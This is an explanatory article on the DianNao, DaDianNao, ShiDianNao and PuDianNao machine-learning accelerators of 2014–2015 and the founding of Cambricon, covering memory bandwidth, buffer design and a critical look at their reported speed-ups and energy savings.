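# The DianNao accelerators (2014–2015) and the company that followed, Cambricon

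## Why did neural networks need a new kind of chip, and who set out to build it?

DianNao, DaDianNao, PuDianNao and ShiDianNao are four designs for machine-learning chips. Researchers at the Institute of Computing Technology (ICT) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in Beijing, published them in 2014 and 2015 with Olivier Temam of Inria, the French national research institute for computer science. Each is an accelerator, a circuit for one family of computations that works beside a general-purpose processor or replaces it. Engineers had already built accelerators for neural networks, but the ICT and Inria researchers argued that moving data to and from memory limits such a chip more than arithmetic does, so memory should shape the design from the start. Two of the ICT researchers, the brothers Chen Yunji and Chen Tianshi, founded the chip company Cambricon in 2016.

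### What a neural network computes

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer, such as the name of an object in it, by passing numbers through a series of layers. The numbers that a layer takes in and gives out are neuron values. Most layers also have weights, which are learned numbers that multiply the neuron values (the DianNao papers call them synapses). In the simplest case, a layer with Ni inputs and Nn outputs computes its output number n as

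yₙ = f( Σᵢ wₙᵢ × xᵢ ), with i running from 1 to Ni

where the x are the input neuron values, the w are the weights and f is a non-linear function. A common choice in 2014 was the sigmoid, f(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which maps any sum to a number between 0 and 1. Without some such function a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still only a weighted sum.

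Training adjusts a network's weights until it gives good answers on example data. Inference runs the finished network on new inputs. Chen, Du and colleagues (2014) designed DianNao for inference only, partly for commercial reasons. Researchers who wanted faster training were a small market, while end users only needed to run networks that someone else had trained. Chen, Du and colleagues said people often assume, wrongly, that a product must keep learning after it reaches the customer. They planned to add training later, since its computations and memory access patterns are fairly similar to those of inference.

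The layer in the formula above is a classifier layer, or fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input through its own weight. One or a few of these come at the end of a network. Most of the layers before them are convolutional or pooling layers, which work on feature maps, grids of neuron values laid out like an image. A convolutional layer slides a small window, Kx wide and Ky high, over its input maps and computes a weighted sum at each position. The window covers the same patch of all Ni input maps at once, so each output value is f applied to a sum of Kx × Ky × Ni products. The weights for one such sum form a kernel. A pooling layer, which has no weights, also slides a window, but over one map at a time, and keeps only the average or maximum of the values inside it.

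A convolutional layer usually applies the same kernel, called a shared kernel, at every position. Some of the largest networks of 2012 instead had a separate, "private" kernel for each position. Machine-learning researchers disagreed at the time about whether private kernels were worth having. Chen and colleagues suggested that hardware designers might be able to contribute to the debate, because the two kinds of kernel place such different loads on memory.

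### How often each number has to come from memory

A chip designer can choose among several kinds of memory. SRAM sits on the same chip as the arithmetic circuits and is fast but bulky. eDRAM also sits on the chip but takes up less space. According to *Diannao Family*, the group's later overview of its four designs, 10 MB takes 20.73 mm² as SRAM and 7.27 mm² as eDRAM in a 28-nanometre process. DRAM, the computer's main memory, sits on separate chips and can hold gigabytes.

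DRAM accesses also use most of the energy. In the model that Chen and colleagues used, one 256-bit read from main memory uses 17.6 nanojoules, or about 1.1 nanojoules for each 16-bit weight. Their 16-bit multiplier draws 0.58 milliwatts, or about 0.0006 nanojoules per multiplication at roughly one clock cycle per nanosecond. By this rough estimate, fetching a weight takes well over a thousand times as much energy as multiplying by it. The chip's energy use therefore depends heavily on how many times it can use a number before fetching it again.

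For a classifier layer in its plainest form, the paper gives the number of memory transfers as

Ni × Nn + Ni × Nn + Nn

The first term counts the inputs, which the program reads again for every output. The second counts the weights, one for each pair of input and output, and the last counts the outputs, which the program writes once each. One of the paper's test layers has 960 inputs and 20 outputs, and comes from a network that labels objects such as buildings and vehicles in street scenes. It needs 19,200 multiplications and 38,420 transfers, about two transfers per multiplication. The researchers simulated a processor's cache (the SRAM that holds recently used data) feeding an arithmetic block that handles 16 inputs for each of 16 outputs per cycle. This rather small layer required a memory bandwidth of 120 GB/s.

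A programmer can remove most of the first term by loop tiling, splitting the computation into blocks small enough for their data to stay on the chip during reuse. The chip then reads a block of inputs once and uses it for many outputs. Tiling doesn't reduce the second term, because each weight belongs to a single pair of input and output and is used only once per run of the network. Removing the first term alone should halve the traffic, and *Diannao Family* reports a reduction of about 50% for the classifier layer.

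By contrast, a convolutional layer from the same street-scene network reuses each weight many times. It has a 9 × 9 window, 32 input maps and 48 output maps, which makes 124,416 weights if every output map uses every input map. The window fits into the 500 × 375 input maps at 492 × 367 positions, so with shared kernels each weight is used in about 180,000 multiplications per image, compared with one in the classifier layer. The layer also reuses its inputs heavily, because neighbouring windows overlap and every output map needs the same inputs.

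Layers with private kernels use different weights at each position, so each weight is used only once per image. Chen and colleagues put the weights of one very large layer of this type at hundreds of megabytes. Pooling layers have no weights to fetch, but they gain less from tiling because they reuse inputs only where windows overlap.

Weights stay the same from one image to the next, so a chip with room for all of them would need to fetch them only once. Chen and colleagues thought this feasible for networks with shared kernels, which they said had millions of weights, few enough to fit in a processor's second-level cache. That looks optimistic for the larger networks of this kind. *Diannao Family* gives 60 million weights for the image-recognition network that Krizhevsky and colleagues published in 2012. At 16 bits each, those would fill 120 MB, while the cache that Chen's group simulated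 held 2 MB. Networks with private kernels had tens or hundreds of millions of weights, and the largest of the time had a billion.

### What earlier hardware left out

Around 2013, most people ran neural networks on hardware designed mainly for other purposes, such as ordinary processors, GPUs and FPGAs. Ordinary processors had vector instructions (SIMD), which apply one operation to several numbers at once. A 128-bit unit, for example, handles eight 16-bit numbers. GPUs, originally designed for graphics, do something similar on a much larger scale. FPGAs are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

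Specialised circuits also existed. In 2011, Farabet, LeCun and colleagues had presented NeuFlow, an inference accelerator for vision networks. They organised its computation and registers around the sliding window. Chen and colleagues judged that this exploited the overlap between windows but ignored much of the reuse across input and output maps. NeuFlow also had no significant on-chip storage and relied on a DMA unit, a circuit that copies data to and from main memory without occupying the processor. A larger chip by Kim and colleagues, with 128 small vector processors, could recognise up to ten objects at 60 frames per second, but it implemented one model of vision and could not run the networks then winning competitions.

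Other groups left memory out of their measurements. Temam had published an accelerator in 2012 that ran a network with 90 inputs, 10 intermediate neurons and 10 outputs in 15 nanoseconds. It used 974 times less energy than a processor core, but that comparison deliberately excluded the energy of memory accesses. Such figures can mislead because of Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts dominate. If arithmetic accounts for half of the energy, then eliminating its energy use entirely would only halve the total.

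Temam's 2012 network was small enough to lay out whole, with a multiplier on the chip for every weight. This is the most natural design and can be the most efficient, because data travel only from one neuron to the next, but it quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. Chen and colleagues laid out several such layers for a 65-nanometre process at TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips for other firms). A layer of 16 neurons with 16 weights each took just under 0.71 mm². A layer of 32 neurons with 32 weights each took 2.66 mm², almost four times as much, because doubling both dimensions quadruples the number of multipliers. At that rate, a layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 weights each would cover about 2,600 mm², so just one of a network's many layers would be far larger than any ordinary chip.

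Intel's engineers had faced a similar limit around 1990 with a chip called ETANN, although they were short of transistors and their networks were small. They had a limited set of physical neurons take turns doing the work of a larger network, while on-chip memory held the weights and intermediate results. Chen and colleagues also used this kind of time-sharing. By 2013, however, the weights of a large network no longer fitted on the chip, so the circuit had to keep exchanging data with DRAM, and organising that exchange had become one of the main design problems.

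### The researchers and their backers

Temam had come to neural networks through a different problem, the growing number of defective transistors that engineers expected on future chips. Neural networks tolerate errors, whereas a single bad transistor can wreck most custom circuits. In *The Rebirth of Neural Networks*, a keynote at the computer-architecture conference ISCA, Temam (2010) recalled that Intel and Philips had built commercial neural-network hardware in the 1990s. It did not last because general-purpose processors improved so fast that software did the same job better, and because its uses seemed too narrow. Temam thought that defects, new kinds of application and the arrival of deep networks could revive it. By December 2012, when the Technion (2012) in Israel announced a talk by Temam, one neural-network design had recently gone to manufacture, and Temam was heading an Inria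 group on technologies "beyond Moore".

Chen Yunji, born in Nanchang in 1983, spent more than ten years working on Godson (also known as Loongson), a Chinese family of general-purpose processors, and was a chief architect of the Godson-3, according to the Institute of Computing Technology's page *Yunji Chen*. His younger brother, Chen Tianshi, studied mathematics as an undergraduate and received a doctorate in computer science in 2010. The brothers started university at 14 and 16, according to the South China Morning Post's *The brothers behind Cambricon, the chip start-up powering China's AI ambitions*. The decision to work on AI chips came around 2009, and Chen Tianshi later described it as "out of the mainstream".

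The brothers and Temam were already working together in 2012, when they and seven co-authors published *BenchNN*, which addressed the old complaint that accelerators had narrow uses. They argued that because supply voltages had stopped falling, chipmakers could no longer add processor cores without exceeding the power budget, and would do better to give some of the area to accelerators. An accelerator is worth its area only if many programs can use it, so they wrote neural-network versions of 5 of the 12 applications in PARSEC, a standard set of test programs for processors, and found the quality of the results competitive. This was decent evidence that the programs could use such a chip, but it left open whether anyone would rewrite them to do so. Memory became the central concern only with DianNao, after much larger networks had appeared.

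Funding for DianNao came from several countries. Chen and colleagues thank Google for a Faculty Research Award and Intel for support through its Collaborative Research Institute for Computational Intelligence. They also list two grants from the French research agency ANR and Chinese funding from sources including the National Natural Science Foundation, the state's 863 technology programme and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The acknowledgements of *Diannao Family* mention Google and Intel again, but not the ANR grants.

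*Diannao* is the Chinese word for computer, literally "electric brain", and each later name adds a syllable in front of it.

| Design | Meaning | Conference |
|---|---|---|
| DianNao | computer | ASPLOS, Salt Lake City, March 2014 |
| DaDianNao | big computer | MICRO, Cambridge (UK), December 2014 |
| PuDianNao | general computer | ASPLOS, Istanbul, 2015 |
| ShiDianNao | vision computer | ISCA, Portland, 2015 |

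The papers on the first two accelerators, DianNao and DaDianNao, won best-paper awards. ASPLOS (2014) gave one to DianNao and another to K2, an operating system for mobile devices. DaDianNao was chosen from five nominees, according to the programme of *The 47th Annual IEEE/ACM International Symposium on Microarchitecture* (2014). In May 2016, Chen Tianshi wrote on his academic homepage, *Tianshi Chen*, that the joint ICT and Inria team had designed all four accelerators between 2012 and 2014 and then closed the project. He added that the team would not use the name DianNao for anything else.

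## How does DianNao compute a layer, and how fast was it?

DianNao's arithmetic block, the Neural Functional Unit (NFU), computes a layer in small pieces, each time taking in 16 input values and working on 16 outputs at once. It sits beside three small SRAM buffers: NBin for input neuron values, SB (the synapse buffer) for weights, and NBout for outputs. Each buffer exchanges data with main memory through its own DMA. A simple control unit runs through a list of instructions, each of which sets the next task for the NFU and all three buffers.

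### The arithmetic

In each clock cycle the NFU receives 16 inputs and 256 weights, one for each pairing of an input with one of 16 outputs. In the first stage, 256 multipliers form all the products. In the second, 16 adder trees sum them, one tree per output. Each tree has 15 adders: eight add the 16 products in pairs, four add those results in pairs, and so on down to a single sum. Registers keep a running total for each output, because a layer usually has far more than 16 inputs. The third stage stays idle until all of an output's inputs have been processed, then applies the non-linear function. A pooling layer doesn't use the multipliers, and the second stage finds the average or maximum.

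An exact sigmoid would require an exponential and a division. DianNao instead approximates the curve with 16 straight segments. On segment number i it computes

f(x) ≈ aᵢ × x + bᵢ

which takes one multiplication and one addition. A small memory holds the 16 pairs of coefficients, and a programmer can load different ones to get a different function, such as the hyperbolic tangent.

DianNao uses 16-bit fixed-point numbers, with 6 bits for the integer part and 10 for the fraction, so neighbouring values are always 1/1024 apart. Processors and GPUs more often used 32-bit floating-point numbers, which cover a far wider range but need larger circuits. Chen and colleagues found that, in the same 65-nanometre process, a 16-bit fixed-point multiplier was 6.10 times smaller than a 32-bit floating-point one and drew 7.33 times less power. At those sizes, 256 floating-point multipliers would cover about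 2 mm², and 256 fixed-point ones about a third of a square millimetre, compared with 3.02 mm² for the whole of DianNao.

Using 16-bit fixed-point numbers instead of 32-bit floating point reduced accuracy only slightly. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a network misread 3.37% of the digits with 16-bit arithmetic and 3.11% with 32-bit. Results on six other small data sets were similar, and earlier researchers had found that even 8 bits made almost no difference. However, Chen and colleagues ran these tests on small networks, not on the large ones they designed the chip for.

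### Why three buffers work better than a cache

A processor would keep all three kinds of data in one cache, which stores data in lines of a fixed width. DianNao needs 512 bytes of weights per cycle but only 32 bytes of inputs. With 512-byte lines, it would waste energy on every 32-byte read, and with 32-byte lines, it would need 16 reads to collect the weights for one cycle. DianNao therefore uses separate buffers, with 512-byte rows in SB and 32-byte rows in NBin and NBout. Each buffer has 64 rows, so SB holds 32 KB and the other two hold 2 KB each.

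Separate buffers also prevent conflicts. A cache chooses where to put data by its address, so a stream of new weights can push out inputs that the program is about to use again. Cache designers reduce these conflicts by allowing several places for each piece of data, but a fast cache then reads all of those places at once and keeps only one result. Chen and colleagues estimated that reading 64 bytes from a 32 KB cache with eight possible places took 3.15 times as much energy as reading 32 bytes from a cache with one. The wider read accounts for some of the difference, but DianNao would have needed lines eight times wider still.

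The drawback of using buffers is that software must manage where data goes. This is hard for general-purpose programs, whose memory accesses are difficult to predict. DianNao only has to run three types of layer, so the group wrote three small code generators instead of a compiler.

The order of accesses is known in advance, so the software can also queue memory requests long before the NFU needs the data. This requires buffers that can accept new data while the NFU reads from them, a feature that raised the energy of a read by 24% for a 64-row neuron buffer. Loading early hides the delay of each memory access but doesn't increase the amount of data the memory can deliver per second.

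### One classifier layer, step by step

Chen and colleagues illustrate loop tiling with a classifier layer that has 8,192 inputs and 256 outputs. At 2 bytes each, the inputs take up 16 KB, eight times the capacity of NBin. The software therefore splits them into eight chunks of 1,024 inputs, or 2 KB each, and the computation runs as follows:

1. The DMAs load the first chunk of inputs into NBin, and the weights that connect it to the first 16 outputs into SB. These 16,384 weights fill SB exactly.
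2. The NFU works through the 64 rows of NBin, one per cycle, and adds the products to its 16 running totals.
3. These totals are only partial sums, because seven chunks of inputs are still to come. The NFU moves them into a row of NBout and starts on the next 16 outputs, using the same inputs with new weights.
4. After 16 such rounds, NBout holds partial sums for all 256 outputs. The DMA loads the second chunk of inputs, and the NFU takes the partial sums back, one row at a time, and adds to them.
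5. During the eighth chunk the sums become complete. The third stage applies the sigmoid, and a DMA writes the 256 outputs to main memory.

DianNao keeps partial sums in NBout so that it doesn't have to write them to main memory and read them back for every chunk. This takes no extra storage, because the buffer would otherwise be empty until the first outputs were ready.

For this layer, tiling the inputs saves little traffic. The 16 hardware neurons already share every input they receive, so even without chunks the inputs would cause only about 256 KB of traffic, compared with 4.2 MB for the weights. (The halving of traffic described earlier is relative to a program that reads every input again for every output.)

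The weights also determine how long the layer takes. The arithmetic takes 8,192 cycles (eight chunks of 16 rounds, with 64 cycles per round), or about 8.4 microseconds at 1.02 nanoseconds per cycle. Chen and colleagues assumed a main memory with a bandwidth of up to 250 GB/s, and at that rate the 4.2 MB of weights take about 16.8 microseconds to arrive. Even with perfect preloading, the multipliers would therefore be idle half the time.

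Real memory would have made the problem much worse. *Deep Networks and CNNs*, a set of 2019 lecture notes from the University of Utah, says the NFU needs roughly 512 GB/s of weights to run at full speed, while a typical DDR3 or DDR4 memory channel supplies about 16 GB/s. DianNao would need 32 such channels, and the best processors had only a handful. With one channel, the example layer would take about 260 microseconds, and the arithmetic would occupy only about 3% of that time.

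The remedy in the Utah notes is batching, which means running several images through the layer together so that each weight is used for all of them. DianNao can do this with different instructions and no change to the hardware. At 250 GB/s, two images at a time would be enough to balance arithmetic and memory, but a single 16 GB/s channel would require more than 30. Batching also delays the result for any image that has to wait for others. Convolutional layers with shared kernels need batching less because their weights can stay in SB while the NFU moves across the image.

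### The measurements

Chen and colleagues produced a layout, the complete geometric plan of a chip, for TSMC's 65-nanometre process. The design covers 3.02 mm² and draws 485 milliwatts, not counting main memory. The three buffers take up more than half of the area and about 60% of the power, while the NFU accounts for a little over a quarter of each.

The NFU performs 496 operations per cycle in convolutional and classifier layers: 256 multiplications and 240 additions. At 1.02 nanoseconds per cycle, that is 486 billion operations per second, but the paper reports 452 GOP/s (billions of operations per second). The paper most likely uses "giga" to mean 2³⁰, about 1.074 billion, as programmers often do for memory sizes. Its other peak figure, 482 GOP/s for 528 operations per cycle, is consistent with this.

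The group tested DianNao's speed on ten of the largest layers in recent networks: five convolutional, three pooling and two classifier layers. The networks detected faces in YouTube videos, read house numbers and traffic signs, and labelled street scenes and photographs. The group compared DianNao with a single simulated processor core running at 2 GHz, with a vector unit that could perform eight 16-bit operations per cycle. They searched for good tile sizes for the core's software and wrote its inner loops in assembly language, making it 3.92 times faster than an ordinary C++ version.

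On average, DianNao was 117.87 times faster than this core and used 21.08 times less energy, including the energy of main memory. The speed-up varied widely between layers:

| Layers | Speed-up over the simulated core |
|---|---|
| Both classifier layers and the largest convolutional layer | 629.92 (average) |
| The other four convolutional layers | 195.15 (average) |
| Pooling layers with 100 and 256 feature maps | 25.73 and 25.52 |
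| Pooling layer with 12 feature maps | 2.17 |

The largest gains came on layers whose weights or inputs arrive in long, regular streams. DianNao loads these streams in advance. The simulated core had no prefetcher, a circuit that loads data into a cache before it is needed and that commercial processors normally have. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this and expected a prefetcher to cancel the extra gain on the three layers in the top row. If those layers had gained only as much as the other convolutional layers, the average gain across all ten layers would have been about 83 instead of 118.

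It is also unclear whether the speed-up of 117.87 is a ratio of cycle counts or of actual time. The group measured time in clock cycles and compared the speed-up with a ratio of 62, which is DianNao's 496 operations per cycle divided by the core's 8. But the core's clock ran about twice as fast, so the ratio of operations per second is only about 30. If 117.87 is a ratio of cycle counts, the gain in actual time would be about half as large.

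Waiting for data slowed DianNao considerably. The group simulated an ideal version whose data were always ready in the buffers, and it was 4.36 times faster on average and 66 times faster on the pooling layer with 12 feature maps. DianNao's DMA fetches data across feature maps, so with so few maps it had to issue many short, inefficient requests. The group planned to fix this with a DMA that could also fetch along the height and width of the window.

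Layers with few maps also leave arithmetic units idle, because each of the 16 hardware neurons works on a different output map in a convolutional layer. *An Accelerator for High Efficient Vision Processing* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2017), a later paper by members of the same group, gives the extreme case of a layer with one input map and one output map. Only one hardware neuron then has useful work, and DianNao runs at a sixteenth of its peak speed.

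A single processor core was a fairly weak baseline, because many researchers already ran their networks on GPUs. According to the University of Utah notes, a GPU outperformed DianNao by about a factor of two. The notes don't give a source for that figure or list the layers tested, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison with the core. They add that the result depends heavily on memory bandwidth. DianNao's assumed 250 GB/s was generous, since the Nvidia K20M, a large GPU card that the group used in later comparisons, had 208 GB/s.

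On small networks, however, DianNao was faster than the GPU. Du and colleagues tested ten small vision networks on the K20M and on a reduced DianNao with 64 multipliers and 62.5 GB/s of memory bandwidth. They lowered the bandwidth from 250 GB/s because they considered the original figure unrealistic for a chip beside a camera sensor. Their new design, ShiDianNao, was 28.94 times faster than the GPU and 1.87 times faster than the reduced DianNao, which implies that the reduced DianNao was about 15 times faster than the GPU. The GPU did badly because such small computations couldn't keep its 2,496 hardware threads busy.

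When the DianNao paper appeared in March 2014, the chip was planned but not yet manufactured, so its results were estimates. A C++ simulator counted the cycles, and design software estimated area and power from the layout. The area and power estimates are probably reasonable because the layout was complete, but the speed results are less certain because they also depend on assumptions about the memory.

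### Why main memory still used most of the energy

DianNao's 21-fold energy saving is modest for an accelerator. Earlier designs, including Temam's from 2012, had reported savings of about 500 times or more, but those figures excluded the energy used by main memory. When Chen and colleagues excluded it for both DianNao and the processor core, DianNao's advantage grew more than tenfold, in line with the earlier results.

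In a classifier layer, the NFU uses 512 bytes of new weights in each cycle of arithmetic. Fetching them takes 16 reads from main memory and, in the group's energy model, about 282 nanojoules. The whole of DianNao uses only about 0.5 nanojoules per cycle, so fetching the weights takes more than 500 times as much energy as processing them. The University of Utah notes use a different published figure for memory energy and reach almost the same result, 35 nanojoules for every 64 bytes, or 280 nanojoules for 512 bytes.

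DianNao itself draws 485 milliwatts, but a memory that delivered 250 GB/s at the same energy per byte would draw about 137 watts. A device containing DianNao could use much less power only with a slower memory, which would slow its classifier layers in proportion.

Convolutional layers with shared kernels fetch far fewer weights, but they must still reload their inputs for each new set of kernels put into SB. Main memory used the most energy there too, far more than NBin and NBout, which came next. Across DianNao's test layers, main memory took more than 95% of the energy, according to Du and colleagues. The simulated processor core used about two thirds of its energy on computation and one third on memory. More efficient arithmetic could save a great deal of energy on the core, but on DianNao, eliminating all the energy used by arithmetic and buffers would have cut the total by less than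 5%.

The University of Utah notes credit the group with identifying a very important problem and proposing the first solution, but judge that DianNao did little beyond tiling to relieve the memory bottleneck. That criticism seems fair for classifier layers and for convolutional layers with private kernels. Chen and colleagues had themselves concluded that any further energy savings would have to come from main memory.

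## How did the three later designs change DianNao?

DaDianNao and ShiDianNao keep all of a network's weights in on-chip memory to reduce the time and energy spent accessing main memory, a problem DianNao left unsolved. DaDianNao spreads very large networks over many chips, while ShiDianNao runs small vision networks on one chip beside a camera. PuDianNao still depends on main memory, but it can run other machine-learning methods as well as neural networks.

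### DaDianNao: a billion weights without main memory

A network with a billion weights was huge for machine learning in 2014, but *Diannao Family* points out that it would need only 8 GB of memory, even at 64 bits per weight. No single chip could hold that much, but a group of chips could, if each stored a share of the weights and had the circuits to compute with them.

DaDianNao keeps the weights in place and moves only the neuron values, because there are far fewer neuron values than weights. The classifier layer that illustrated loop tiling, with 8,192 inputs and 256 outputs, has about 2.1 million weights but only 8,448 neuron values.

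The designers first considered giving each chip one large NFU that would handle 64 inputs for each of 64 outputs, according to *2014 MICRO DaDianNao*, a set of Chinese-language notes on the original paper. This NFU would have needed 65,536 bits of weights per cycle. Supplying them from four memory banks would have required more than 260,000 wires, which would have taken up too much of the chip. They instead divided the same 4,096 multipliers among 16 tiles, each with an NFU the size of DianNao's and 2 MB of eDRAM for weights.

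Each eDRAM row holds 512 bytes, or the 256 weights that an NFU uses in one cycle. The University of Utah's *Lecture* on DianNao and DaDianNao explains that each tile has four banks and reads them in turn because a read takes three cycles. At the chip's 606 MHz clock speed, the eDRAM supplies each tile with about 310 GB/s of weights and the whole chip with about 5,000 GB/s, compared with 208 GB/s for the K20M graphics card.

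The software divides a layer's outputs equally among the tiles and stores the weights for each output in the tile that computes it. Another 4 MB of eDRAM at the centre of the chip, for a total of 36 MB, holds the layer's inputs and outputs. A fat tree, a branching network of wires, carries each block of inputs from the centre to all 16 tiles. Each tile multiplies the inputs by its own weights and keeps the partial sums nearby. The finished outputs return along the tree to the centre, where they become the next layer's inputs.

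Larger networks need several chips, arranged in a square grid. Each chip connects to its neighbours through four links that use HyperTransport 2.0, a standard commercial interface, and carry 6.4 GB/s each. The tiles of each chip hold 32 MB, so those of 64 chips hold 2 GB, enough for about 1.07 billion 16-bit weights. The 60-million-weight network of Krizhevsky and colleagues would fit on four chips. A network of 100 billion weights, a size that language models passed in 2020, would need about 6,000 chips.

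DaDianNao can also train networks, which DianNao could not. For training, the chip can rearrange the stages of its NFUs and switch to 32-bit arithmetic. Training needs the extra precision because it changes the weights in many small steps, and a step much smaller than 1/1024 would be lost in DianNao's 16-bit format. But storing the weights at 32 bits instead of 16 would halve the size of network that fits.

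The group completed a layout for a 28-nanometre process, the same generation as the K20M's. One chip covers 67.73 mm² and has a peak speed of 5,585 GOP/s. In simulations on some of the largest layers then known, the average results were:

| | One chip | 64 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for weights | 32 MB | 2 GB |
| Power | about 16 W | about 1,000 W |
| Speed relative to one K20M | 21.38 times | 450.65 times |
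| Energy saving relative to one K20M | 330.56 times | 150.31 times |

The single chip's advantage probably comes mostly from memory. Its peak arithmetic speed is only about 1.6 times the K20M's 3.52 trillion floating-point operations per second, but it can deliver weights about 24 times as fast. The energy figure is also plausible, since the whole graphics card uses about 225 watts, according to the University of Utah slides.

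Using 64 chips was only about 21 times as fast as using one (450.65 ÷ 21.38), a third of the ideal speedup. The likely cause is communication. In a classifier layer every output depends on every input, so each chip has to send its inputs to all the others. For example, the weights of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs exactly fill the tiles of one chip, which needs 4,096 cycles, or 6.8 microseconds, for the arithmetic. If 64 chips shared the work perfectly, they would need only 0.1 microseconds. But each chip would also have to receive nearly all of the inputs, about 8 KB, which takes 0.3 microseconds even with all four links running at full speed. Each hop between chips adds 80 nanoseconds, and opposite corners of an 8 × 8 grid are 14 hops apart.

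The chips can hide some of this time by working on one block of inputs while the next arrives. Convolutional layers with shared kernels also need much less communication. According to *2014 MICRO DaDianNao*, each chip can keep a copy of all the kernels and work on its own part of the image, so it exchanges only the values near the edges of that part.

The energy saving fell for the same reason. Using 64 chips for a twenty-first of the time takes about three times as much total chip time per task. Energy use rose only 2.2 times, presumably because a chip draws less power while it waits. The links take half of each chip's power and about a quarter of its area.

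*Diannao Family* describes communication as "usually not a bottleneck", which is hard to reconcile with these results. The group did look for faster links, and the later journal version, *DaDianNao* (2016), evaluates electrical and optical connections. It reports that 64 chips were 656.63 times faster than a GPU and used 184.05 times less energy. Both figures are better than the original ones, but if the single-chip result stayed the same, the speedup is still well short of 64 times that of one chip.

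### ShiDianNao: vision beside the camera sensor

In a typical phone or security camera, the sensor sends each image to DRAM, and a processor reads it back to analyse it. *ShiDianNao* (Du, Fasthuber and colleagues, 2015) proposed putting an accelerator next to the sensor instead. Images would go straight to the accelerator, which would send only the answer, often a few bytes, to the main processor.

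This requires a network small enough to fit in SRAM. The group's ten test networks included LeNet-5, which reads handwritten characters, and several that detect or recognise faces. No layer needed more than 45 KB for its inputs or 118 KB for its weights. The version Du and colleagues published in 2017 has 460 KB of SRAM, including 300 KB for weights. Storing every control signal for every cycle of a typical network would have taken more than 600 KB, so the designers made the instructions compact enough to fit in 1 KB by having each one describe many cycles of regular work.

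The larger vision networks of the time were far too big for this design. *Diannao Family* uses the 60-million-weight network as an example when it argues that a whole convolutional network can fit in a small SRAM, but that network's 120 MB of weights take up about 400 times the capacity of ShiDianNao's weight buffer.

ShiDianNao also arranges its arithmetic differently, because DianNao leaves up to 15 of its 16 hardware neurons idle on layers with few maps. The waste may be greater still, because the 16 multipliers in each hardware neuron normally take their inputs from 16 different input maps. ShiDianNao has an 8 × 8 grid of processing elements that all work on neighbouring points of the same output map, so a single map can use the whole grid.

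Each element computes one output value from start to finish. For a 3 × 3 window, this works as follows:

1. Every element reads the input in the top left corner of its own window. The chip sends the same kernel weight to all of them, and each element multiplies the two numbers and stores the product.
2. Every window now needs the next input to the right. Most elements get it from their right-hand neighbour, which has just used it. Only the elements at the right edge of the grid read from the buffer.
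3. After the first row of the window, most elements get their inputs from the neighbour below, and the bottom row of the grid reads new ones.
4. After nine multiplications, each element has a complete sum, and the grid moves on to another block of the output map.

Without this sharing, a grid of only 25 elements would need more than 52 GB/s of bandwidth from the on-chip buffers to run a layer of LeNet-5. On that network's first layer, sharing cut the traffic from the input buffer to a 64-element grid by 73.88%.

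Part of the grid sits idle when a layer's output maps are smaller than the grid. One of the test networks has a layer with output maps of 5 × 5 values, which occupy only 25 of the 64 elements. ShiDianNao ran this network slightly slower than the reduced DianNao used for comparison. The designers considered letting elements work on different maps at once, but decided it wasn't worth the extra control circuits and harder programming.

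In 2015, the group reported a 65-nanometre layout of 4.86 mm² that drew 320 milliwatts and was 60 times as energy-efficient as DianNao. The 2017 journal version describes a larger design of 5.94 mm² that drew 336 milliwatts and was 54 times as energy-efficient as DianNao. The 2017 comparison again uses the reduced version of DianNao.

Almost all of that saving comes from avoiding DRAM. When Du and colleagues assumed that the reduced DianNao's memory accesses used no energy, ShiDianNao was only 1.41 times as efficient, so the better grid and buffers account for a small part of the 54-fold gain. These comparisons include the energy ShiDianNao uses to fetch its images from main memory. When the images came directly from a sensor, its advantage over the reduced DianNao rose to 72.56 times.

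The chip is fast enough for some live video. On the slowest of the ten networks, it processes a region of 32 × 32 pixels in 0.079 milliseconds. A 640 × 480 image contains 1,131 such regions, which overlap by half their width, so the chip takes 89 milliseconds per image, or 11 frames per second. A version with four grids, which occupies 8.50 mm² and uses 1.44 watts, reached 56 frames per second at 1280 × 720. That speed is an average over all ten networks, so it is not directly comparable with the 11 frames per second.

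### PuDianNao: a bet against relying on neural networks alone

In 2015 it was not yet obvious that neural networks would dominate machine learning. *PuDianNao* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2015) argued that an accelerator for only one kind of method becomes useless if the task changes or the user prefers a different method. It cited the No-Free-Lunch theorem, according to which, roughly, all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

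The theorem is weak support for a hardware decision, because the problems people want to solve are a small, unusual subset of all possible problems. The practical arguments in *Diannao Family* are better. If a straight line can separate two classes of data, a large neural network may fit the noise in the examples and do worse than a simple linear method. Financial traders often preferred linear regression because it was simple and they could see how it reached its results.

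PuDianNao runs seven methods: k-means, k-nearest neighbours, naive Bayes, support vector machines, linear regression, classification trees and deep neural networks. They have many basic operations in common. Neural networks and linear regression multiply pairs of numbers and add up the products. K-means, which sorts data points into groups, and k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a point by looking at similar ones, both measure distances such as

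d² = Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

PuDianNao has 16 arithmetic units, each with six stages: a counter, adders, multipliers, an adder tree, an accumulator and a stage for other operations such as sorting and non-linear functions. The counter is useful for naive Bayes, which mostly counts how often things occur together. A program selects the stages it needs. For example, to compute a distance, the adders can subtract, the multipliers square the differences and the adder tree sums them. Small separate units handle rarer operations such as division.

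DianNao divides its memory into inputs, weights and outputs, which doesn't suit methods that have no weights. The researchers therefore looked at reuse distance, which is how much other data a program uses before it returns to the same item. They found that in tiled programs these distances usually fell into two or three groups. So PuDianNao has an 8 KB HotBuf for inputs that are reused soon, a 16 KB ColdBuf for inputs with longer reuse distances, and an 8 KB buffer for outputs and temporary results. In k-means, for example, a program compares every data point with the same few group centres, so it reuses the centres much sooner than the points.

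PuDianNao's layout covers 3.51 mm² in a 65-nanometre process and draws 0.596 watts. Its peak speed is 1,056 GOP/s, more than twice DianNao's, but nearly three quarters of those operations are additions. PuDianNao has 272 multipliers, compared with 256 in DianNao's main multiplying stage, so it wouldn't necessarily run a neural network twice as fast.

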